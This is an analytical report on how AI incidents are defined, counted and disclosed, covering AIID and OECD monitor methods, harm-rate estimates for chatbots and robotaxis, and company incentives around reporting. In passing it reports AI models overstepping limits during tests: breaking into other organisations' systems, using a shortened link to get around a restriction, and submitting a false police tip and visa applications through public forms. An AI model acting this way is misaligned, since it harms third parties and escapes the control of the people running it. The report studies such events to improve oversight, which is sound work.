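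A good argument for the broader term is that many of these actions would not qualify as incidents under any of the definitions compared here, so a company that published only incidents would leave them out. A model that uses a shortened link to get around a limit has harmed nobody, but the same behavior could be dangerous in a system with more access. McGregor and colleagues made a similar argument for "issues" in 2022.

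A disadvantage of "unintended" is that it classifies events by what the developer wanted, rather than by what happened to other people, as "incident" does. It therefore groups the false tip with the shortened link, since both were unintended. It also obscures the question of whether the developer was responsible. Anthropic did not intend to mislead the police, but a false submission was a foreseeable result of having a model carry out invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages without prohibiting it from submitting forms.

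Anthropic's ranking has the same limitation. From a security perspective the tip was trivial, since the model used a public form in the ordinary way. To a detective or a bereaved family, it could matter more than a break-in that exposed a few test accounts. Anthropic noted that Claude seemed to have been producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. That matters for how engineers should correct the behaviour, but a detective who had followed up the tip would have wasted the same amount of time either way.

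The company can use both terms if it applies them to different things. "Unintended action" suits a collection of model behaviours that includes harmless ones. Each entry could also note who was affected and whether the event meets the AIID's or the OECD's definition of an incident. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but these notes would not need to include the names.

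### Whether companies should judge first

Companies have strong reason to want to assess an event first, because they hold the logs. Without those logs, nobody would have found most of Anthropic's break-ins. Even Hugging Face, which detected its attacker and reconstructed the attacker's actions, could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward.

They can also argue that early reports mislead. Anthropic attributed the errors in its July explanation partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Those errors mostly concerned why the models acted as they did. Its account of which kinds of systems the models entered and what they did there seems to have been accurate, although it missed the fourth break-in. This suggests that a company can publish the basic facts early if it presents its explanation as provisional, and that the risk of error is a better reason to delay labeling an incident than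 to delay disclosing it.

The argument for outside review begins with a conflict of interest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all judging their own products, and each could describe an event in terms that made its models look safer. Helen Toner, executive director of the research centre CSET, told Forlini that OpenAI should share far more about the Hugging Face break-in so that others could learn from it (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). After Anthropic's October report, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who used to head the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification" (Bot Mutiny).

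Outside review helped even before it formally started, because Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing material for METR. Under their agreement, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought it needed. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could check its analysis.

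METR gets much better access than a journalist or an AIID editor, but that access depends on Anthropic's consent. A company with more to hide could choose a less demanding reviewer or none at all. The review also began with events that Anthropic had already judged serious enough to disclose. A stricter arrangement would let the reviewer randomly sample events that staff had classified as minor, read their reasons, and check whether anyone had warned the affected organisations. Such a sample at Google could have included the three Gemini break-ins until the Wall Street Journal called.

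## One incident or many, and what the counts show

Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May 2026 during tests that had the same open internet connection. An archive could record this as one incident, because the cause was the same, or as three, because there were three victims. Any total of AI incidents depends on many such choices, as well as on the definition of an incident.

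A tally of AI incidents can count events, database records, news reports, victims or single harmful outputs. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in one record with 18 reports, so they could add one, two or 18 to a total. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, used a copy of the AIID with 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports, so mistaking reports for incidents would overstate the total almost fivefold.

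### How AIID editors separate events

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a report as evidence and an incident as the event behind it. In their example, a local news report describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator later issues a notice about its investigation. The editor attaches the notice to the existing record. The same rule applies to later articles that add victims or correct figures, and to a lawsuit, recall, fine or apology that follows from the event, so a case that spends years in court still counts as one incident.

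Suppose a robotaxi with the same software blocks another ambulance in a different city. This is a separate event, but it may be what the AIID calls a variant. A variant must involve the same AI system and substantially similar causes and harm. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, or if the causes differ, the guide recommends linking the two events as "related incidents" instead.

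Editors can also give a repeated event its own incident record if combining it with an earlier one would hide differences in the people, places or official responses. They could therefore count ten cases of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance as one incident with nine variants or as ten incidents.

A coordinated campaign can be a single incident if a source presents it as one operation with the same actors, tools, targets and aim. Suppose a group spreads 200 fake videos of politicians before an election, and one of them leads to an official complaint. An editor may record the campaign as one incident and that video as another, and link the two. Atherton and McGregor allow both records if the smaller event is useful on its own to someone searching the archive, but they warn against creating a record for every post. The separate record makes the complaint easier to find, but the video is then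 counted twice in statistics, and a researcher would have to follow the links to remove the overlap.

Harm that builds up over many decisions is harder to count. If a lawsuit shows that a hiring tool wrongly rejected 10,000 applicants over two years, the editors may treat the rejections as one ongoing incident. If a study finds the same pattern but identifies no particular cases, the pattern counts as an "issue" and adds nothing to the incident total. One rejected applicant whose story reaches a newspaper can add as much to the total as the 10,000 in the lawsuit.

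The number of records can stay the same while the number of victims changes. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, they found six matching records for 2022 and six for 2024. They estimated that the 2022 records covered six wrongful arrests and that the 2024 records covered between 15 and 71.

### How AIM groups news stories

After the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has classified an event, its software checks whether the event is already on record. According to the OECD, the software turns the event's summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of existing entries. The measure is cosine similarity:

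similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lists' lengths as vectors. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1 because they point in the same direction, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. The software picks the 10 most similar summaries, and a language model then judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it finds no match, AIM creates a new entry.

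This method can merge separate events or count one event twice. If pupils at two schools make fake nude images of their classmates in the same week, the summaries may be so similar that the model merges the two events. A second entry for the same event is likely when coverage continues after the four days in which AIM adds articles to an event. In the robotaxi example, a notice issued three months later would be mainly about a regulator and an investigation, so its summary might not look much like the original one about a blocked ambulance.

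The strike on the school in Minab has at least four entries in AIM but one record in the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or years after it, as analysis and trend stories replace the first reports. An event followed by a lawsuit or an inquiry can therefore produce more AIM entries than an equally harmful one that journalists soon stop covering.

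AIM also creates entries for statistical findings. It labels OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) an AI incident because, according to the entry's generated explanation, the harm was already occurring and the article measured its extent. Under the AIID's rule on aggregate studies, a finding like this would normally be classified as an issue. AIM counts it as one incident, just as it counts a single passenger's broken arm.

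The table compares how the two databases would probably treat some of these cases. The entries for AIM are inferences from the OECD's published method.

| Case | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi blocks an ambulance | One incident | One entry |
| A regulator issues a notice about it three months later | Another report in the same record | Probably a second entry |
| The same system blocks an ambulance in another city | A variant or a new incident | A new entry, unless the software merges the two |
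| A group spreads 200 fake videos | Usually one incident | One entry or several, depending on the timing of the coverage |
| One of those videos leads to an official complaint | Possibly a separate incident as well | Possibly a separate entry |
| A study finds that chatbots repeat false claims more often | An issue | One incident, if AIM treats the harm as already occurring |

### Chatbots and self-harm in the two databases

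Mengesha and colleagues examined whether chatbots had become more harmful to people who talk to them about suicide or self-harm. Among conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, they compared how many in 2024 and in 2025 had a chatbot that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Their unit is a conversation, so one person could account for several, and a harmful conversation need not have led to an injury.

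They then used language models to search both databases for matching entries, and inspected the results themselves.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching records | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: individual cases after removing duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |

The matches rose sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in AIM. Most of AIM's matches were reports of actual self-harm and the lawsuits that followed, or composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. Mengesha and colleagues removed the composite stories and duplicates from AIM's 77 entries for 2025, which left three cases.

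A rise from one case to three is weak evidence of a trend. If each of the four cases had been equally likely to fall in either year, at least three would have fallen in 2025 about 31% of the time (5/16). The AIID's rise from two individual cases to six is only slightly stronger evidence. By the same calculation, at least six of the eight would have fallen in 2025 about 14% of the time.

The AIID's other six matches for 2025 were three reports of safety tests and three composite stories. The testers deliberately elicited harmful replies, so those reports show that chatbots could give such replies, but not how often they gave them to people in distress.

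The composite stories had a much larger effect on the estimate of harm. For each matching record, a language model estimated the smallest and largest number of harmful conversations it might cover, and the software added up the results. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two records account for nearly all of the increase:

- An OpenAI statement gave figures on users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts.
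- An assessment of several platforms counted chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms, including suicide and self-harm.

The range of 10,014 to 110,025 mixes different units, and neither record counts harmful conversations. OpenAI's statement was about people at risk, many of whom may have received an appropriate reply. The other record was about characters, each of which could have had thousands of conversations or none.

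The third composite story was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. It added little to the estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues treat database totals as a lower bound, because actual harm can't be less than recorded harm. This reasoning works for individually documented cases, but not for a model's guess about how many conversations a composite story covers. Under their own procedure, an analyst should not report a trend if either period has fewer than three matches, and the AIID had only two for 2024. They acknowledge that the database figures are unrepresentative and use them mainly to check that the direction of the trend agrees with a separate estimate.

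The same problem affected their search for investment scams that used deepfakes. AIID matches rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, while the upper estimate of victims rose from 1,101 to 970,166. Evidently, a few broad records can determine the estimate when a model calculates the number of victims from incident records.

### From a count to a rate

A count of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

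recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations or miles driven. Suppose that in one year people have a million conversations with a chatbot, 2,000 of those conversations cause harm, and one in 200 of the harmful ones reaches a database. The database gains 10 records. If it gains 30 the next year, people may have used the chatbot three times as much, conversations may have caused harm three times as often, or journalists may have reported three times as large a share of the harmful cases. We can't tell which from the count alone.

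To separate exposure from harm, Mengesha and colleagues made estimates that did not depend on the databases:

1. They estimated the number of people in the US who used chatbots each week. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, of whom about 18% were in the US, and it received about 75% of visits to the main AI services. This gives roughly 34 million US users of all chatbots (140 million × 0.18 / 0.75). By December 2025 the estimate was 243 million.
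2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. OpenAI had published that figure in October 2025 for ChatGPT users whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied the number of conversations by the share of replies that OpenAI considered "undesired". They put it at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

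| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm: conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

On these figures, total harm rose by two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by 44%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because exposure grew while harm per exposure fell. If both had grown, they would call it "escalating". "Mitigating" can mislead, since the 2025 estimate includes 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the 2024 estimate.

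### Assumptions that could overturn the result

The fall in the ratio of harm to exposure, from 0.60 to 0.33, provides less new information than it seems to. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's figure for the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share again. It is 60% for 2024, and for 2025 it is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each month. The ratio essentially applies OpenAI's assessment of its own models to every chatbot in the US.

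The estimated fall in harm per exposure depends entirely on the last five months of 2025, because the estimates assume no improvement before August. If GPT-5 had done no better than the earlier models in real use, harm per exposure would not have changed, and harm in 2025 would have been 7.2 million conversations (12 million × 0.6).

Several assumptions therefore need to hold:

- **OpenAI's tests resemble ordinary use.** The company measured undesired replies in "challenging" conversations, where a model is probably more likely to fail. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million may then be far too high, and the improvement in ordinary conversations could be larger or smaller than in the tests.
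- **OpenAI's "undesired" means what the study means by harm.** A reply could fall short of the company's standard without encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it.
- **People used the default model.** Anyone who chose an older model after August 2025 would not have benefited from GPT-5's improvements.
- **Length made no difference.** Models can get worse over long conversations, and the newer ones have improved in this respect. Many of the known suicides followed thousands of messages.
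- **Other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT.** Its share of users fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so this assumption became more important.

We can test the last of these assumptions with simple arithmetic. Suppose ChatGPT had 60% of the conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots stayed at the 2024 level of 0.60. Harm per exposure would still fall, but only to 0.44 (0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.60). To cancel the fall, nearly every reply from the other chatbots would have to be undesired. This assumption is therefore less likely to reverse the overall result than the ones about OpenAI's tests. But it could hide a worsening risk for teenagers, who are prominent in the known cases and often use character platforms.

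The 0.15% figure matters less for the rate than for the totals. If it is wrong by the same proportion in both years, the totals change but harm per exposure does not. Exposure would have fallen only if the figure dropped by more than two-thirds between 2024 and 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues give a 58.6% probability to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". They assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of about 1.5. They also treat these errors as independent, although the harm estimates were built from the exposure estimates, so the percentages are a poor guide to how likely the result is to be right.

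### A stronger case: driverless cars

Mengesha and colleagues had better data on driverless cars, because companies must report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator. The regulator recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles.

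In this case the harm and the exposure come from different sources, so dividing one by the other gives new information. The mileage is the weak point because Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate the 2025 figure from Waymo's public milestones and estimates of the company's share of the market. But the crash rate would have stayed the same only if the true figure were about 108 million miles instead of 187 million, and an error that large seems unlikely.

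The crash count may include the same crash more than once, because two companies may report it or one company may file a second report when it learns more. A new version of the reporting rule also took effect in June 2025, so the two years may not be fully comparable. Companies must report crashes regardless of fault, so 5.5 crashes per million miles is not a rate of AI failures.

### More incidents, but not a larger share of AI news

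The OECD writes on AIM's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation at the AAAI conference on AI research, uses the same data but reports that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related events "remains stable". The two descriptions may cover different periods, but neither shows incidents taking up a growing share of AI news.

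This share compares incidents with the amount of AI news, not with how much people use AI, so it doesn't measure safety. If 100 of 1,000 AI news events are incidents in one year and 150 of 2,000 in the next, the share falls from 10% to 7.5%. But if the number of people using AI grew by only 20%, incidents per user rose by 25%. A wave of stories about AI companies' stock prices could also lower the share without any improvement in safety.

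The OECD's February 2026 paper on trends looks at how coverage in AIM is divided among 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes have a growing share, some have a declining share, and others have a share that rises and falls. A theme's share can decline even when its number of incidents grows. For example, a theme that falls from 20% of 1,000 entries to 15% of 2,000 has grown from 200 entries to 300.

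Even the growth in AIM's total is hard to measure. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, AIM added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025. Its total rose from about 13,664 entries at the end of February 2026 to about 19,672 in early December, or roughly 650 a month. The rate appears to have doubled partly because the 2026 totals include hazards, which the 2025 figure may not. When Mengesha and colleagues checked AIM, 63% of its entries were incidents. If that share held in 2026, AIM added about 410 incidents a month, about a quarter more than the 2025 figure. The OECD has also changed its categories and reclassified older entries, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

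The AIID's totals depend on how hard its editors search. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 records between February and April 2026, but many described earlier events, and some came from a concentrated search of news from the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe. The editors added 148 between May and July. The 36% increase measures growth in the archive, not a change in how often AI did harm.

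Sorting the records by the date of the event partly solves this problem, but it makes the counts for recent years too low until the editors catch up. When the date of an event is unknown, the guide allows the date of a lawsuit or news report instead, so harm done in 2023 can appear under 2025.

### Claims that a count can support

A raw count can establish that a type of harm has happened, and roughly the minimum number of times, if someone has removed duplicates and checked that the entries describe real events. For the AIID, that minimum is a count of documented allegations. This is often enough for a designer or regulator who needs to know whether a risk is only theoretical. Six documented cases of chatbots and self-harm justify an investigation, but they can't show how common such cases are.

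Mengesha and colleagues think even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many others go unrecorded. This is plausible for fraud. They cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. The claim is less plausible for rare events that attract heavy coverage. If newspapers report nearly every death in a robotaxi crash, and each death produces several AIM entries, the count could exceed the true number.

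Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that incidents recorded in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first 10 months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. These figures are good evidence that documented harm is growing, and the total matters to anyone who has to help victims or pay compensation. They don't show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of weekly chatbot users in the US grew sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025, far faster than the number of AIID incidents.

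Counts are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Suppose one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents and 100 million users, while another has 10 incidents and 5 million users. The second has fewer incidents but five times as many per user (2 per million compared with 0.4). Even the per-user comparison would be fair only if journalists were equally likely to report on both companies. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of what the archive misses. They add that a country or industry with no recorded incidents may still have had some.

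Better incident records would not be enough for some harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI providers when a harm is very common, as with sexual deepfakes made without consent, or too private for most people to report, as with conversations about suicide. The only figures Mengesha and colleagues could use on how many users have such conversations came from OpenAI, and as of May 2026 Google had not published figures for Gemini.

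## How incentives shape what gets recorded

A database or regulator can count only the events that someone chose to report, and the people who choose often gain or lose by reporting. A company may face an investigation after it discloses a failure, while a newspaper gains readers by covering a dramatic one. These incentives affect how many events enter the record and which kinds.

### Why companies might under-report

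The argument that companies report too few incidents when they classify their own has four premises:

1. The company learns of an event before outsiders do.
2. Calling the event an incident costs the company something.
3. The rules are vague enough for the company to call it something else.
4. Outsiders rarely check the decision.

If all four hold, a company that cares mainly about money will tend to decide doubtful cases in its own favour. Suppose reporting an event would cost it $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and being caught concealing the event would cost it $50 million. Staying silent is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 10% (5/50). Even if discovery were certain, the maximum penalty of $1 million under California's SB 53 would not be enough to make this company report unless it also feared for its reputation.

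A company usually knows first about events inside its own systems. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many cases. By November, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached only record 1812. Many of the companies' cases were probably too minor for the database, but the comparison suggests how many classification decisions companies make out of public view. Companies are less likely to know first about harm that happens elsewhere. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and a family may find a harmful chatbot conversation long before anyone at the company reads it.

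Anthropic's filing for its public share offering describes how incidents could harm the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks to investors. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, making safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation more likely. It also warned about the effects of a serious incident involving another company's model.

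Disclosing an incident can hurt a company. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised the department's systems. The next day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the rule directly to the disclosure. The task force called the model's use of government systems "fraudulent". Another company might conclude that it is safer to say nothing, although the reaction would probably have been worse if the State Department had traced the applications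 to Anthropic on its own.

The premise about vague rules is well supported, since the reporting laws depend on terms such as "serious" and "becomes aware". The federal mandate adds to the uncertainty because the task force called reporting a national security obligation but, as Aydogan notes, specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the mandate as the task force's first "action". A week after the announcement, the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

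Vague rules can also lead companies to report too much. If a missing report could bring a heavy penalty and an unnecessary one carries little risk, a cautious lawyer will report every doubtful case. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a similar pattern in companies' warnings to investors about cybersecurity. These warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings whatever their actual exposure. The warnings were about possible events, so they are only indirect evidence that companies would over-report actual ones. OpenAI's report to the EU about the German wiki, which it probably had no duty to send, is a closer example, but it is a single case.

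### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Some outsiders did check the companies' decisions in 2026. METR reviewed Anthropic's transcripts, but only with the company's consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which doesn't need consent, opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. In mid-October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

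*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), published the day the company presented its share offering to investors. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them.

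The request for marketing materials matters because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised strong safeguards while its internal files described repeated failures, the agency could argue that the company had misled customers. An event that no AI law required the company to report could become evidence against it under consumer law. This makes concealment riskier and weakens the premise that nobody checks.

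But the investigation also gives companies a reason to keep poorer records, because managers who expect the FTC to read their incident reports may write fewer of them or describe events more mildly. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. It is too early to be sure, because OpenAI also received a subpoena and the FTC plans to send demands to more organisations.

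### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

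OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify which information or which policies.

Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired employees wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

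The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting information that would help an attacker or a rival, and a researcher can break a rule while trying to improve safety. But for incident reporting, the remaining staff's beliefs matter most. If they think Korbak lost his job for speaking frankly to METR, they will be more guarded with the next reviewer, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

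### Companies that volunteered damaging facts

The strongest evidence against the under-reporting argument is that companies published a lot in 2026 that embarrassed them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed break-ins that two of the affected organisations had not noticed, and a company intent on hiding its failures would not have disclosed them.

There are several possible explanations. In the letter to prospective shareholders that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization", so it may have more to lose than most companies if someone catches it concealing a failure. Irregular, the testing firm, also knew about break-ins involving several companies, which made silence risky for all of them. Some staff presumably also thought disclosure was right.

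Nobody has measured how many events remain undisclosed, because outsiders see only the ones that came out. Google did not disclose its Gemini break-ins until a newspaper asked. The evidence supports the claim that companies tend to leave out doubtful cases, particularly when they don't expect anyone to find them, but it doesn't support the claim that they hide most serious incidents.

### What companies tell their investors

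Allmendinger and colleagues compared public incident records with what companies told their shareholders. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can be liable for misstatements.

The study began with 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor (AIM), recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates and removed AIM entries in which no harm had occurred. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved an SEC-registered company, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings from before and after the incident.

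Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, assigned each incident and each relevant passage in the filings to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and gave a supporting quotation for each label. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a sample. For incidents, agreement between the two models (kappa) was 0.88 to 0.90 on the risk type and 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages, and agreement with Opus was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages.

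These scores are far higher than the 0.31 reviewers reached on severity in MIT's pilot, perhaps because naming a kind of harm is easier than ranking its severity. But both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, and the human check covered only about 1% of the incidents.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned about harmful content in its filings, so the study counts the risk as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after the event.

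Across the 1,901 incidents, the results were as follows:

- In 950 cases (50%), the company never disclosed the risk type.
- In 845 cases (44.5%), it disclosed the risk type both before and after the incident.
- In 99 cases (5.2%), it disclosed the risk type, or reported the incident itself, only afterwards.
- In seven cases (0.4%), it had disclosed the risk type before the incident but dropped it afterwards.

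Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. They also rarely became more specific after an event. For example, Meta warned of security problems with AI agents in its January 2026 filing. In April, hackers got its AI support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts, but Meta revised the passage only in general terms in its next filing.

The filings covered 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They covered only 2% (4 of 169) of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include damage to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power. Overall, the share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

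Allmendinger and colleagues infer that companies mainly disclose the risks that could cost them money. Discrimination by an AI system has particular victims who can sue, unlike a slight decline in the reliability of news. The inference is plausible, though the study did not measure costs. A company's own incidents seldom prompted it to disclose a new type of risk. Of the 972 times a company began disclosing one, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT's release. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies took up these risks together after that release, rather than gradually copying the first to disclose them.

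The difference between 67% and 2% depends partly on how narrow the risk categories are. The table uses Allmendinger and colleagues' broader categories and shows the share of incidents whose risk was never disclosed.

| What counts as the same risk | All incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of seven broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
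| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With seven domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as disclosing harm to the whole information ecosystem, which is a good reason to prefer the finer categories. The gap remains at every level, but quoting only the 2% exaggerates it.

### Why investor filings are an imperfect test

The SEC requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so the 1.7% figure does not mean that companies illegally concealed the other 98.3% of incidents. One misleading image in Google's search results will hardly affect Alphabet's share price. Amazon's size may also explain why it had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues treat missing disclosures as an absence of information, not violations of the law.

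The study also omits incidents that only the company knows about, which matter most to the under-reporting argument. All its cases came from public databases, which draw mainly on the news, so outsiders already knew about them. A company may see little point in telling shareholders what they can read in a newspaper.

A match can also be very loose. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as disclosing the risk of the false statements its Bing chatbot made in long conversations. Two models each checked a sample of 94 matched incidents and found that the filing described the harm in 89, but about half of those descriptions were general, so even 50% coverage is a generous estimate.

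The study covers only SEC registrants, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, a private company, is linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet.

The law may encourage vague wording, because a broad warning, or none, can be safer for a company than a precise one that soon goes out of date. Investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a company may mislead investors if it presents a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $100 million to settle an SEC case of this kind.

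Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly favour "double materiality", which would require companies to disclose their effects on other people as well as the risks to shareholders. Such a requirement would do more to get social harms disclosed than stricter enforcement of the present rules, which exist to protect investors.

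### What journalists, plaintiffs and editors select

Journalists don't share the companies' interest in silence, but they have to choose stories that people will read. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha and colleagues) points out that databases built on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic, diffuse or systemic harms. A robotaxi hitting a pedestrian gives a reporter a time, a place and a photograph, all of which are missing when a benefits system underpays thousands of people by a small amount each month. Most of those people may not know that software was involved.

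Coverage also varies widely among events that make the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 AIID incidents, each with between one and 58 reports. Some of the difference must reflect how serious the events were, but the fame of the company and the victim probably matters too. Companies rarely add their own account. The AIID began inviting developers and deployers to respond publicly, but only 5.8% of new incidents had a response when Richards and colleagues wrote.

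There is tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI receive more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. Events with powerful victims may therefore leave fuller records than equally harmful events with less powerful victims.

Plaintiffs add facts that companies would not have volunteered, since a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. They also have reason to stress the part AI played and to sue companies that can afford to pay. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A complaint like this can support a database entry, but it presents one side's case. Campaigners also have reason to favour vivid examples of the harm they want to stop, and may overlook cases that complicate their argument.

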